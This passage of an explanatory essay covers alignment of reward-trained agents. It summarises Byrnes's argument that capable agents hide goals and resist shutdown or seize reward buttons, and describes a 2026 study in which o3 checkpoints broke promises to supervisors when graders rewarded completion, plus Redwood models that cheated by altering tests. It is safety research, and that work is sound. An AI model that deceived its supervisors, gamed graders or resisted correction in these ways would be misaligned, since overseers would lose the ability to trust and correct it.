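### Fixing faults as they appear

Engineers already deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. Engineers could build many impressive and profitable systems this way without anyone solving the underlying problem.

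The method works only if the agent allows the correction. An agent that plans well enough will plan around anything that might stop it, including its programmers, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. If it wants something they would object to, it has a reason to hide this until they can no longer switch it off. Byrnes argues that many goals lead to this behaviour. For example, a robot with the built-in hunger LeCun describes has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from its charger.

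Goal misgeneralisation often corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning, because a disappointing result changes the agent's estimates. Byrnes identifies two exceptions: actions that can't be undone, such as the agent rewriting its own reward function, and options the agent deliberately avoids. A robot that wrongly expects the cook to hate being asked questions may never ask one, and so never learn that it was wrong.

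One reader of Byrnes's post argued that specification gaming also makes agents less useful. If an AI doing research learns to write papers that merely look good, it won't make discoveries, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build very powerful systems. Byrnes answered that they could get by with a reward button. A company could tell an AI to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after checking that the money was real. This would work until the AI was able to seize the button. The reader thought that an AI that could earn that much could probably seize the button already, so getting it to do the job honestly would require real progress on the problem.

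The same reader suggested using AI systems with untrustworthy motives, under tight restrictions, to help find a solution. Byrnes objected that the systems would learn to produce arguments that convince people, whether or not the arguments are correct. The reader thinks it is usually much easier to check a solution than to find one. They disagree mainly about whether this holds for research on AI motivation. Byrnes points out that experts in that field have argued for years without settling basic questions.

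Another reader thought that ordinary human feedback would prevent the more lurid examples, because an agent would get bad feedback for bullying people, and learn not to, long before it was strong enough to force them to praise it. Byrnes argued that a strong enough learner discovers when the usual rule doesn't apply, just as a chess program that learned early on that losing its queen is bad can later learn when to sacrifice it.

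Byrnes's argument is persuasive for agents that can foresee and defeat correction, but Silver and Sutton's method could still be useful for weaker ones. For example, a household robot could learn a lot about a cook's preferences from the cook's complaints if it is easy to switch off and its mistakes are easy to see.

### When the model knows both preferences

A test of whether an agent disregards a goal it knows about requires an agent that knows both what its developers want and what earns it a reward. In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). During reinforcement learning, a program called a *grader* scores a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues measured *reward-seeking*, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes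 the grader rewards.

A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader will behave in the same way whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, U the users, f one style and ¬f the other, the measure is

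gap = rate of f when G prefers f and U prefers ¬f − rate of f when G prefers ¬f and U prefers f

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader wants. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model had no examples of model behavior to copy.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

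The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
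| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. In one illustrative transcript, it recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that its answers usually get marks for passing tests, so it made the promise and broke it. This is a clear case of a model that knew what its developers wanted and did something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, describes a simpler case. A late version was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

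The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5. A model trained to please users was an exception, because it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

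The trend should be read with caution because it comes from a single training run and was weaker or mixed on some sets of tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on another model would be hard to interpret. Most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and none involved a body. Robots do learn from automatic graders, as SIMA 2 did when a program checked its tasks in games, but Højmark and colleagues' results don't show whether such training makes a robot favor what its grader rewards over what the person in the room wants.

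### Models that do what people mean

Language models trained to follow instructions often do act on the goals they recognise. SayCan's robot chose a healthy snack, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Byrnes accepts that the apparent kindness of today's chatbots is mostly genuine. In his explanation, a model that learns to predict the next letter also produces that letter when asked to write, so learning how a considerate person would answer is a large part of answering considerately. A robot gets no such benefit from learning to predict a cook's movements, because predicting how someone else's arm will move doesn't make the robot's own arm move.

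Some robots are closer to chatbots in this respect than Byrnes's contrast suggests. A vision-language-action model that copies demonstrations learns to predict the commands a person sent to the robot's arm, then sends the commands it predicts. If the people in the demonstrations rinsed knives before putting them away, the model will tend to do so too, even if it gets no reward for it. An agent that mainly practises for reward, as Dreamer 4 did in its imagined games, has more opportunity to lose such habits if they don't increase its reward.

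Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as reward accounts for more of what models learn, and the o3 results suggest the same. But those results come from versions without safety training, so they are poor evidence of how the released o3 behaved. They also don't show that all training by reward has this effect. Developers use rewards based on human ratings to teach chatbots to follow instructions, so the effect depends heavily on what the grader checks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even before Redwood trained it to cheat, while Kimi K2.5 hardly did.

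Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may not fix the problem once a model is seeking reward. Penalising a broken promise might teach the model to value honesty, or it might teach the model only that this grader checks for broken promises. The model's behaviour would look the same in either case as long as the grader was checking.

Their method could be adapted to a household robot. One copy would learn that its grader rewards putting knives straight in the drawer and that the cook wants them washed first. The other would learn that the grader rewards washing them first and that the cook wants them put straight in the drawer. If both copies do what they think the grader wants with the oniony knife, learning more about what the cook wants won't change where they put it.
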